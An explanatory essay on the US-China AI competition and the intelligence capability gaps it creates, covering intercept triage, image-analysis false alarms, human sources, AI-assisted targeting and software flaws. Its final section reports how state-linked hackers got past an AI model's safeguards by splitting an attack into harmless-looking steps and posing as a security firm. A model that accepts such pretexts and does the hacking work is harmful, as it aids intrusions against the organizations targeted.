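# The AI arms race between states and the intelligence capability gaps it creates

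## What states are racing for, and what a capability gap is

The "AI arms race" is a competition among states to build artificial intelligence and use it for spying, code-breaking, hacking and war. The United States and China are the main competitors. Smaller powers take part where they can afford to, most visibly with drones. Each state wants to find out what its rivals are doing before they can hide it, and to act on what it learns before they can respond. There is a capability gap between two states when the first can do one of these things and the second cannot, or does it much worse.

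States are also racing for wealth. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, compared AI with industrialization. In 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing, and China had about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent and China had 6 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than four-fifths of the world's land. Scharre thinks the larger long-run advantages of AI may come the same way, from a more productive civilian economy that can pay for more military power.

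### The stages of intelligence work

Intelligence officers usually divide their work into five stages. In tasking, an agency turns a president's question, such as whether a neighbor is about to attack, into instructions about which rail yard a satellite should photograph and which telephones its engineers should try to tap. Collection produces signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and human intelligence, which comes from people, usually through officers who recruit secret sources. It also produces a great deal of imagery. Processing makes this material readable by decrypting a message, translating a call or labeling the vehicles in a photograph. In analysis, analysts decide what the material means and how sure they are. Delivery gets their judgment to the person who asked in time to act on it, and the answer usually prompts another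 question.

The order is a textbook simplification, since analysts constantly send collectors back for more, but it shows how the stages limit one another. A service that records a million calls but can translate a thousand of them can, for most purposes, use only those thousand.

None of this requires AI built for spying. Software that translates and summarizes contracts for a law firm can do the same for intercepted calls, and a program that counts cars in a retailer's parking lot can be trained to count tanks. R. David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, said in Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that models that are merely good at making PDFs and marketing emails also help someone who wants an official to open a malicious attachment. Scharre compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine because it is a general-purpose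 technology, with weapons as one of very many uses.

Private companies, rather than governments, run most of the race, and they do it for profit. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, from a Washington think tank, points out that the leading ones are not building weapons, and their most reliable measures of success are revenue and market share. A ministry that wants better intelligence tools therefore has to care about chip factories, power stations and immigration rules for researchers.

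### Three gaps that can point in different directions

The technology gap is the difference between the best AI models available in each state. A model is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general models existing at a given time. American companies lead by three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks, as Edelman put it. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, gave an example of why such a lead could matter. If China had been first to a model on the level of Anthropic's Mythos, which has powerful hacking abilities, it could have tried the model on American defenses. But a model made in one state can also be available in another. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so a good Chinese one is available in America too, and Chan says that many American developers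 are fond of them.

The adoption gap is the difference, within a single state, between the AI it could use and the AI its agencies and forces do use. The U.S. Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes such a gap. It says the year's military operations exposed slow buying of innovative technologies and slow, incomplete learning from modern battlefields.

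A knowledge gap, which intelligence agencies call an "intelligence gap", is something a state does not know about a rival's AI. Worry about such gaps is about as old as AI research. *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (CIA, 1964) judged Soviet work to be about as advanced as American work and likely to progress at least as fast. The CIA's analysts relied chiefly on what Soviet scientists had published, and took the unusual freedom of debate in Soviet journals as a sign of how much the regime valued the subject. This was a fair inference about priorities, though journals are a poor guide to what engineers can build. The analysts expected Soviet industry to be able to produce the equipment, but by the end of the decade Moscow had decided to copy IBM's computers.

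A state can lead on one of these and trail on another because they depend on different things. Frontier models require advanced chips, a lot of capital and a few very good researchers, and Chan sees no way for Chinese labs to match American spending on these. Adoption requires usable data, procurement officers who can sign a contract, and users who trust the tool. Chan expects China to move faster in robotics and other physical uses of AI because it has the largest supply chain for components and the most factories to put the machines in. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* thinks that a three-month lead in models "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at turning AI into faster operations. Scharre similarly said, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, that getting tanks and aircraft first mattered less than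 working out what to do with them.

How much states know about each other's capabilities is a separate matter. The United States publishes its defense budgets and China publishes much less, which should favor China. But Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, while the leading American companies keep theirs private, which favors the United States. Some important capabilities are hard to observe in any country. Scharre told Rodriguez that you can count a rival's ships, but it is very hard to know whether the rival's algorithm for coordinating a drone swarm is better than yours without fighting.

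### The security dilemma

The standard explanation for why a state that only wants to be safe would join such a race is the security dilemma, a term from the political scientist John Herz that Robert Jervis made famous in 1978. Many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Suppose one country automates its air defenses to react in seconds. Its neighbor, whose missiles now look less useful, automates its own launch decisions to keep up. Neither wanted a war, but both now have less time to think in a crisis. In 2016 Robert Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, publicly worried about how the United States would respond if competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster but worse at making them.

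Charles Glaser, another political scientist, questioned Jervis's definition by asking why it is bad to make a rival less secure, a question Scharre takes up. Often it isn't bad, since an insecure rival may be deterred. The harm comes from the rival's response, which can cancel the gain or leave both sides worse off. Scharre gives the example of poison gas, which Germany pursued in the First World War partly out of fear of French research. The result was more suffering on both sides and no significant military advantage for either.

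An arms race driven by fear looks much the same from outside as one in which a state wants to dominate. Glaser calls states that want to dominate "greedy". A state caught in a security dilemma would hold back if it could be sure that its rival was holding back too, but a greedy state would use its rival's restraint to gain an advantage. Reassurance therefore calms a frightened state but helps a greedy one, while a show of strength deters a greedy state but frightens the other kind into building more.

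Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, writes that both countries would be safer with restraint, yet each speeds up because it fears falling victim to the other. He calls this a prisoner's dilemma, which is a little stronger than his description. If fear is all that drives them, a believable promise by one country to stop would be enough to stop the other, but in a true prisoner's dilemma each side gains by building even when it knows the other has stopped.

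### What the two governments have written

Official papers support either reading of states' motives. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), made up of the American spy agencies, calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" in its *Annual Threat Assessment*, published in March. The agencies write that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, which the progress of other powers is challenging. They name China as the most capable competitor and say it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030, using its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships to spread AI at scale. They also report that militaries have already used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions. They twice caution that humans must keep control of the machines and of how people use AI, and that the risks of autonomy need careful engineering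 before anyone deploys these systems broadly.

The agencies give AI far more room than they did in 2024 or 2025, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), though they dropped their earlier concern with AI in disinformation and election interference. In the public text they assert the first-mover advantage without arguing for it, and Scharre's point about tanks is a reason to doubt that being first matters so much. They also write that the American lead "is driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own." This is a security dilemma, a term they use about satellites in their chapter on space but not in the section on AI.

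Chinese documents describe the competition from the position of a country that is behind. The State Council's 2017 AI development plan called AI a new focus of international competition and set a goal of making China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The 2019 defense white paper warned of technological surprise and a widening generational gap in technology, and admitted that China's forces lagged far behind the leading militaries. China's confidence has grown since then. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) dates the change to early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and seemingly surprised China's own leaders. In July 2025 the White House published a plan for winning the AI race, and within days China responded with a plan for global AI governance that presented AI as a public good for all countries.

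The request to slow down in that last document does little to show whether China is afraid or seeking an advantage. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and hardware and gains if everybody else slows down while it speeds up. That may be right, but a weaker state that was simply afraid would also ask the stronger one to slow down. The 2030 target doesn't settle the question either. Washington reads it as a plan to displace the United States, but Beijing could compare it to the White House's own talk of winning.

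### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race in the strict sense of the term. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more roughly comparable rivals, caused by the rivalry itself. Military spending ordinarily grew 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race growth exceeded 10 percent and could reach 20 or 25, as in the contest between the British and German navies before 1914. Scharre granted that the United States and China were comparable rivals, but argued that their military spending on AI was too small to meet the definition. Bloomberg Government had put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion for 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

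Scharre's argument holds even if AI spending grows fast, because Wallace's test concerns total military spending, and doubling that $5 billion would have raised the total by less than one percent. Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the budget and spoke of an "adoption competition". He also advised governments to stop using the phrase "arms race", because officials who believe they are in one may cut short the testing of new systems. In 2026 the US interior secretary, Doug Burgum, was still saying that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race."

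Other critics object to the word "race". A race has one finish line, but Chan thinks the United States and China have different goals. American labs are pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which could do practically any mental task a human can. Chinese policymakers want AI used throughout the economy. AGI is not their goal, as Chan (2026) told a House committee in April. His *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, lists three contests that Chinese companies have entered: efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical machines. Edelman suspects that the race is partly a story American officials tell to justify policies they already wanted, while in China it has deeper political and economic roots. These objections seem right about the economy, but they are less reassuring about intelligence and war, where a lead in any of those contests could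 turn into a capability gap whether or not anyone was aiming for AGI.

Since Scharre wrote, the Pentagon has asked for much more money for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. In April 2026 it requested $54.6 billion for the group, which had received $225.9 million the year before. That would apparently be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The Pentagon's total request was $1.5 trillion, 42 percent above the current budget. Growth like that would easily pass Wallace's threshold.

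Congress has not provided it. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), all but $1 billion of the group's money depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. By late November, Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending panel, was saying that Congress had run out of time to pass one. He expected a total closer to $1 trillion, which would mean little or no growth over the current year (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026). Senators have tried to save part of the request with a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the one-time money into regular spending, but that sum has to cover missile defense and other programs as well as drones (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). Wallace's definition also requires two states to be racing, and China's announced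 defense budget rose by 7.2 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025, which is fast but below his threshold.

On the strict definition, Scharre's verdict still just about stands, though the Pentagon has now requested enough money to overturn it. His tone has changed. Writing after the American conflict with Iran, Scharre (2026) warns that the United States will not have the advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons, because cheap versions let small states and armed groups hit back. He always accepted the phrase "arms race" in one sense, which comes from biology. Biologists use it for predators and prey that each grow faster because the other does, with neither getting ahead. Scharre thought in 2021 that armies could fall into the same pattern over the speed of their decisions, and such a race need not show up in a budget.

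## How AI changes spying, analysis and targeting

### Translating and sorting intercepts

An intelligence service that records far more calls than it can translate has to guess which ones matter, perhaps from the caller's number or a short list of words, and nobody hears the rest. AI removes much of the guesswork. Software transcribes and translates every call, groups the calls by speaker and subject, and ranks them so that linguists can start with those most likely to be useful. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to its deputy director, Michael Ellis, whose April 2026 speech is covered in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* notes that the projects included data processing and translation. The Decoder also reports that Israel spent years using AI to sift intercepted material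 before its war with Iran.

If a program wrongly ranks an intercepted call near the bottom because the speakers used a nickname or joked in dialect, nobody listens to it, so nobody discovers the mistake. A linguist's misunderstanding is easier to catch because a colleague can listen to the call again. A careful service would have people review a random sample of the discarded calls, but that would use up some of the hours the program saved.

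Services that collect the most intercepts gain the most from using AI to read them, because services with few intercepts could already read theirs without it. Small services benefit because AI lets them follow languages for which they have no linguists.

### Searching images, and the arithmetic of false alarms

AI can help analysts search satellite images. In *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 Stanford HAI interview, Stanford intelligence scholar Amy Zegart gave the example of looking for surface-to-air missiles across all of China. Analysts spend a lot of time on empty ground, and an algorithm that scans the images first can cut the number of suspect sites. Zegart added that software can count the trucks on a bridge but can't explain what they are doing there, and that analysts who spend less time counting have more time to explain it.

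How much time image-recognition programs save analysts depends on how many false alarms they raise. Suppose a set of images contains 100,000 objects about the size of a missile launcher, and 100 of them are launchers. A program finds 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99,900 objects. It correctly flags 95 launchers, but it also flags 999 other objects, such as water tanks, buses and farm sheds. Under 9 percent of its 1,094 alerts are correct.

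The program is still very useful. If an analyst needs five minutes for each object, looking at all 100,000 would take more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of one person's work. Checking the alerts takes 91 hours, but this is now the bottleneck. If new images arrive every day, the job needs eleven or twelve people who do nothing else.

Detecting more of the launchers would hardly change this. Even if the program found all 100, only 9.1 percent of its alerts would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would help much more, making nearly half of the alerts right. The share of real targets matters just as much. If 10,000 of the 100,000 objects were launchers, 91 percent of the original program's alerts would be right. The same tool can therefore work well over a battlefield full of targets but badly in a peacetime search for a few hidden weapons, such as mobile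 nuclear missiles.

A second check helps a lot only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Such a check, with the same error rates as the first, would reduce the 999 false alarms to about 10 and keep 90 of the launchers, so nine in ten alerts would be right. A radar image or an intercepted call from the site would meet this condition, but a second analyst looking at the same old photograph probably wouldn't.

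Working systems have had worse detection rates than the one in the example. In 2024 the Pentagon's main targeting system, Maven, reportedly recognized a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Image recognition has probably improved since, but an enemy would still choose to move in snow and use camouflage and decoys.

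Weaker states may gain more from AI analysis of satellite images and other open data than the United States, which has had excellent satellites for decades. Commercial companies now sell images sharp enough to tell one model of car from another, and constellations of small satellites pass over the same place many times a day. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, private Chinese companies used AI to analyze such data and published American troop and equipment movements. Washington responded by asking for a halt to the distribution of images, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Expose U.S. Military Movements During Iran Conflict* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of Claude, found that someone linked to Iran had used its models to build a system for tracking American naval positions from public information. The results included ship and aircraft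 transponder codes, queries for commercial satellite images and information on military personnel, according to Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026).

Open material is also the easiest to fake. Soon after the first American strikes on Iran, fake videos of attacks on the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln circulated online, and one user claimed that Iranian missiles had sunk it (GovCon Wire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts*). The US military could easily refute the claim because it knew where its own ship was. A third country with no satellite over the area would have had more trouble checking it.

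### Drafting and checking analysis

The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "coworkers" inside the software they already use. Ellis said these tools would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, flag trends and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, but would not do the thinking. He expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Ellis disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), it may be the first that any service has produced with no human involvement, though the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in their work in 2024.

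Zegart described how a task force she served on proposed "red cells", teams that would use only AI and public information and compete with analysts who have the secret material. An analyst who has spent years with a prized source may stop questioning it. Because the red cells would work from different evidence, their answers could serve as a useful second check and show where the analyst's argument depends on that source.

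The best documented case of AI in analysis so far is a failure. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, quoting a source who said the episode "almost started a war." An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation.

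Schuler points out that the familiar format seems to have made the report look like conventional intelligence. Until recently the format was decent evidence of quality, because an analyst who spent two days writing a report had probably spent some of that time on the sources. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the content. A tool that compares drafts with the agency's standards might not have helped, since the report's prose and layout were apparently fine and the error was about the cargo. Readers should also have been wary because very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even a fairly reliable tool would be wrong more often than right when it flagged such a cargo.

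American officials know about the danger and have mostly decided to accept it. CIA director John Ratcliffe said in mid-2026 that a risk-free approach to new technology "doesn't exist" and that the agency has to move fast, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*. *Software-Defined Intelligence*, by former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier, warns that without change the spy agencies could become obsolete before they notice. The case for speed would be stronger if everyone checked the output in the same way, but officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

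A paper from the Chengdu institute that designs China's J-36 combat aircraft also warns that AI can invent information in combat and calls for careful verification, according to MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat*. The South China Morning Post reported on the paper in August 2026.

### Recruiting and running human sources

Most writing about AI and intelligence concerns analysis. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article in the CIA's journal, deals with case officers, who recruit and run secret sources. Thomas Mulligan, a former case officer now at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI makes their work harder and the intelligence they gather more valuable.

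Secretly meeting agents or exchanging material with them becomes harder because watching people now takes much less labor. Following a trained officer through a city used to take several teams with vehicles and a lot of waiting, and only the most capable services could do it regularly. Cameras at an officer's home, at work and in stations now do part of the job. Because the recordings are kept, a service can look up who visited a hiding place a week before or after the officer did. Software can go through far more footage than people ever could. When an officer walks past someone, a program can assess whether the encounter might be a "brush pass", in which two people hand something over without stopping. It can then identify the passerby's face and start following that person too. Mulligan also expects small drones to cover every exit of a building.

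Mulligan illustrates a limit of such a system with a paper cup. Many people drop cups in the street every day, and occasionally one of them is a case officer making a "dead drop", leaving material for someone else to collect, perhaps on a memory card glued inside the cup. Mulligan doubts that any system could tell this from litter if the officer tosses the cup as carelessly as everyone else does, though placing it gently on the ground would give the officer away.

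False alarms make it much harder to find brush passes across a whole city than to catch them by watching a known intelligence officer. Suppose that cameras in a large city record ten million encounters between passersby in a day, and ten are brush passes. A 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about 100,000 false alerts, more than any service could investigate. But a known officer may pass only 500 people in a day, which would produce about five, few enough for a small team to check. Mulligan therefore thinks that an officer's cover, the ordinary identity that hides the job, will matter more than before, and he expects a bigger role for officers with no official link to their government. He writes that the damage was manageable when Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor, sold the names of the agency's trainees to Moscow, but that the same leak could be catastrophic now.

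AI also helps sources fabricate intelligence. People have long sold invented secrets to spies, but few could keep a false story consistent for years and get it past an agency's checks. A source can now install a model on a private computer and train it on the names, office structure and past reports that the case officer already believes. The model can then produce new reports that fit this material, along with fake photographs and documents that once required an intelligence service's help to make.

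Case officers get new tools against this, though the tools need the same caution. Mulligan cites a system that tracked faces and eye movements and told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but he expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 percent, if 20 out of 1,000 sources are lying, the system would catch about 20 liars and accuse about 20 honest people, so half of its accusations would be false. Cheap drones that confirm whether a source works where he claims may be more useful. Mulligan would also let an AI handle the first conversation with strangers who walk into an embassy offering secrets, since most of them are fabricators, disturbed people or agents sent by the other side. A model given a source's file could advise an officer on what to say, what to avoid and what to wear.

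Some of the sources that intelligence agencies most want now work on AI. A source inside a laboratory could report plans that no satellite would show. A case officer might not recognize a valuable remark about chipmaking or a new kind of neural network, so Mulligan wants all case officers to have basic training in AI. He also thinks some AI researchers could be recruited for an unusual reason: they fear what they are building and may want to help whichever country seems likely to build it carefully. Ellis said the CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, including how China uses AI.

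Mulligan gives three reasons why human intelligence gains value despite all this. The first is an analogy with horse racing, where a few gamblers made fortunes with statistical models in the 1980s. Now every serious bettor has a model and the odds reflect them, so the remaining edge comes from things the models miss, such as a sick horse. Similarly, once every state can afford good satellite pictures and automatic translation, an advantage has to come from secrets that these don't reach, such as a leader's intentions or files on a computer with no network connection.

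The second reason is deception. Suppose officials make important phone calls each day, and their country's counterintelligence service uses AI to generate ten times as many fake ones. Only one call in eleven is real, and a rival that intercepts them all may end up worse informed than before. A human source who knows which calls took place can make the intercepts useful again, even without knowing what anyone said. The third reason is that AI makes electronic messages easier to forge and may weaken encryption, and neither problem affects a memory card hidden in a paper cup.

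These are good arguments that a report is valuable, but they don't settle whether it is worth the risk to the source. The surveillance that makes human sources more valuable also makes each one more likely to end up in prison. Mulligan describes both effects without weighing them against each other, so an agency could accept everything he writes and still run fewer sources. His second argument also depends on sources who know which calls are fake. There will be few such people, and their employer will watch them closely. Mulligan acknowledges that his article is about what case officers should do and has little on what they are doing now.

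### Whether closed states gain more than open ones

A government already has most of what AI counterintelligence requires if it films its streets, controls its telephone companies and can combine the footage and phone data without a warrant. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, seems to have recognized this early. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that the ministry's officers had asked contractors for an AI program that would use cameras, license plates and phone data to compile instant dossiers on people of interest in Beijing's embassy district. In a case that the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2023, Russia's police had used facial recognition to find a lone protester in the Moscow metro. They could use the same cameras to look for a case officer. Neither country's services publish anything like Ellis's account of the CIA, so it is largely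 unknown how well such systems work against trained spies.

Open states are easier for their rivals to spy on. The Chinese companies and the Iran-linked user of Claude needed no spies to follow American forces, because so much information about those forces was public or for sale. A foreign intelligence officer in Washington is also harder to track than an American one in Beijing. American cities have plenty of cameras, but they belong to many owners, and the law limits how the government can combine their recordings.

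Closed states have long been harder to spy on, though technology has sometimes narrowed the difference. In the early 1950s the United States still relied on old German photographs of the Soviet Union, so it built the U-2 spy plane to take its own, as Foreign Affairs' *Spy vs. AI* recounts. Commercial satellites have continued that work. In July 2020 a weather satellite detected a fire at what looked like a construction shed in Iran, and within hours two private analysts in the United States had identified it as an explosion at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Closed governments also reveal information in public documents. Researchers at Georgetown University reviewed thousands of public procurement requests from the Chinese military, according to The Decoder, and found it testing AI for tracking ships, finding targets on land, at sea and in space, and spreading deepfakes. However, the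 military may never get what it requested.

On balance, closed states probably gain, mainly because they can better protect secrets that only a person can reveal. An open state can find a closed state's missile sites from above, but it needs human sources to learn what the leaders intend, and AI surveillance endangers those sources. Leaders of open states also keep secrets, but newspapers report much more of their thinking. The advantage may also spread to small authoritarian states. Once good surveillance no longer takes large teams, they can watch foreign intelligence officers about as closely as only a few great powers could before.

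### From sensor to target

In war, the stages of intelligence lead directly to an attack. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software review drone video from the Middle East. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, and the data company Palantir took over (Democracy Now!). The Maven Smart System now covers almost every step between the sensor and the strike, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

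Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one map of the battlefield. It then produces lists of targets, which an officer can sort by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank by importance. For each target, it finds the unit best placed to attack and suggests a weapon and a route. A commander reviews the plan and approves it on the screen. After the strike, the system processes the damage reports and draws up a new list. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of Maven in late 2024, and other companies' models have been replacing it since the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the uses the company would allow.

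Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that planning now takes minutes instead of hours or days. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Maven with Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of over 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said the tools helped leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. That speed is an advantage against an opponent who moves its launchers or repairs its radars between attacks. But if a proper review of one target takes an hour, reviewing 1,000 in a day takes 125 people working eight-hour shifts. If one target in a hundred is wrong, 13,000 targets include 130 mistakes.

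Ukraine and Israel adopted such systems earlier. The United States used Maven in 2022 to share targeting information with Ukraine, which has since built its own tools for analyzing airstrikes and planning long-range attacks. Ukraine has also worked with Palantir to set up the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers build AI systems using combat data from the war with Russia. Few countries have such data. A program trained on thousands of real vehicles in mud, smoke and snow should raise fewer false alarms than one trained on data from exercises, so recent combat experience can now improve a state's AI as well as its soldiers' skills.

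In Gaza, Israel used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and another called Lavender to pick out people. Lavender marked 37,000 people as linked to Hamas early in the war. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and Local Call that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases, which would mean about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. The officers also said the rules allowed strikes to kill 5 to 20 civilians for each suspected militant. The Israeli military denies these claims and says it assesses every strike to limit harm to civilians. Human decisions about how long to check each target and how many deaths to accept probably affected the death toll as much as the software did.

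The worst known error of the Iran campaign came on its first day, February 28, when the United States hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead. The school had once stood inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, and the school had its own website (Air Force Times). An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the military's official target database. People reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years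 late.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unpublished Pentagon inquiry had found old intelligence, outdated satellite images and excessive trust in AI, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. These accounts can all be true. If the database lists a school as a naval building, a faster system will pass the mistake along sooner. A reviewer who sees the same old entry has "little reason to doubt" it, as Semafor puts it, so adding more reviewers who rely on that entry does not add an independent check.

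The workload was also growing. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that in the weeks before the war the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of possible targets, each with years of intelligence behind it. American doctrine includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anybody asked for it in this case. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said he could barely find people for it as early as 2017. The United States had spent nine years speeding up target production while the number of people who could check the targets shrank.

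AI could also do some of the checking. Some targeting experts want software to compare every entry in the database with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would produce false alarms, but it would use evidence from outside the military's records, which the repeated reviews of the Minab site apparently did not do.

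## Hacking and code-breaking

Hacking and code-breaking depend much more on knowing something the other side doesn't than satellite imaging or human spying do. Better satellite pictures require launching satellites, and a network of human sources takes years to build. A state that discovers a flaw in a program running on a hundred million computers has a possible way into all of them, and can reuse the flaw at almost no extra cost. The same is true of a mathematical result that breaks a common cipher. A new AI model good at finding flaws or proving theorems can therefore open a capability gap within days, before its owner has built or bought anything else.

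Victims of hacking or code-breaking may not notice for years. Germany kept using its Enigma machines until the end of the Second World War while Britain read many of the messages. How long the attacker's advantage lasts depends on the kind of weakness it has found. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it. A cipher is much harder to replace, because manufacturers have built it into chips, bank cards and satellites, and sender and receiver both have to switch.

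### Between the flaw and the repair

A software flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider do something the program's maker never intended, such as reading another user's files. Until the maker learns of it and writes a repair, called a patch, users can do little to protect themselves. Security engineers call such a flaw a "zero-day" because the maker has had no days to fix it. The danger continues after the patch comes out, because users still have to install it and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

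Suppose that every ten days, half of the computers that still lack a patch install it. If attackers need 30 days to turn the patch into a working attack, 12.5 percent of the computers will still be vulnerable when they finish, compared with 93 percent if a model lets them finish in one day.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and write patches sooner, but hospitals may still delay installing them to avoid restarting machines during the working day, and many old devices never receive patches. Defenders have a lasting advantage because a company can search its own code for flaws before it sells the product. AI will probably help attackers more while most software predates such searches, and it may help defenders more after that.

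### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

An intelligence agency that finds a software flaw can use it for spying, or it can report the flaw to the software's maker and lose the use of it once it is patched. Rivals and the country's own citizens run the same software, so a patch protects both.

The best-known American case of keeping a software flaw secret involves the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and also protects the government's own communications. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. It warned Microsoft after losing control of the tool it had built to exploit the flaw, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May, hackers whom the United States and Britain linked to North Korea used it in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in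 about 150 countries, including those of many British hospitals. The attack spread mainly through computers whose owners had not installed the patch.

American agencies use a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaws they find or keep them secret. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process leans toward secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Outsiders can seldom check what the agencies withhold. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of servers. The NSA denied it. In China, rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so the state can learn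 of a flaw before a patch exists.

An agency that keeps a software flaw secret is hoping that nobody else will find it. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of finding it in any one year, the chance over three years is 27 percent, which the agency might accept in return for good intelligence. If better models raise the yearly chance to 50 percent, the three-year chance is 88 percent. An agency also loses less by disclosing a flaw than it used to, because a good model can soon find another. Both changes favor disclosure, though an agency might instead hurry to use the flaws it has before they lose their value.

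### A campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. A few of the attacks succeeded. The hackers got around the model's safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking steps and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defenses. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each attack.

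If that estimate is right, the same number of hackers could run five to ten times as many operations. But Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to confirm its account. People still seem to matter in Chinese operations. In October 2026, the NSA, the FBI and others issued an advisory about hackers linked to China's government who combine automated and hands-on methods.

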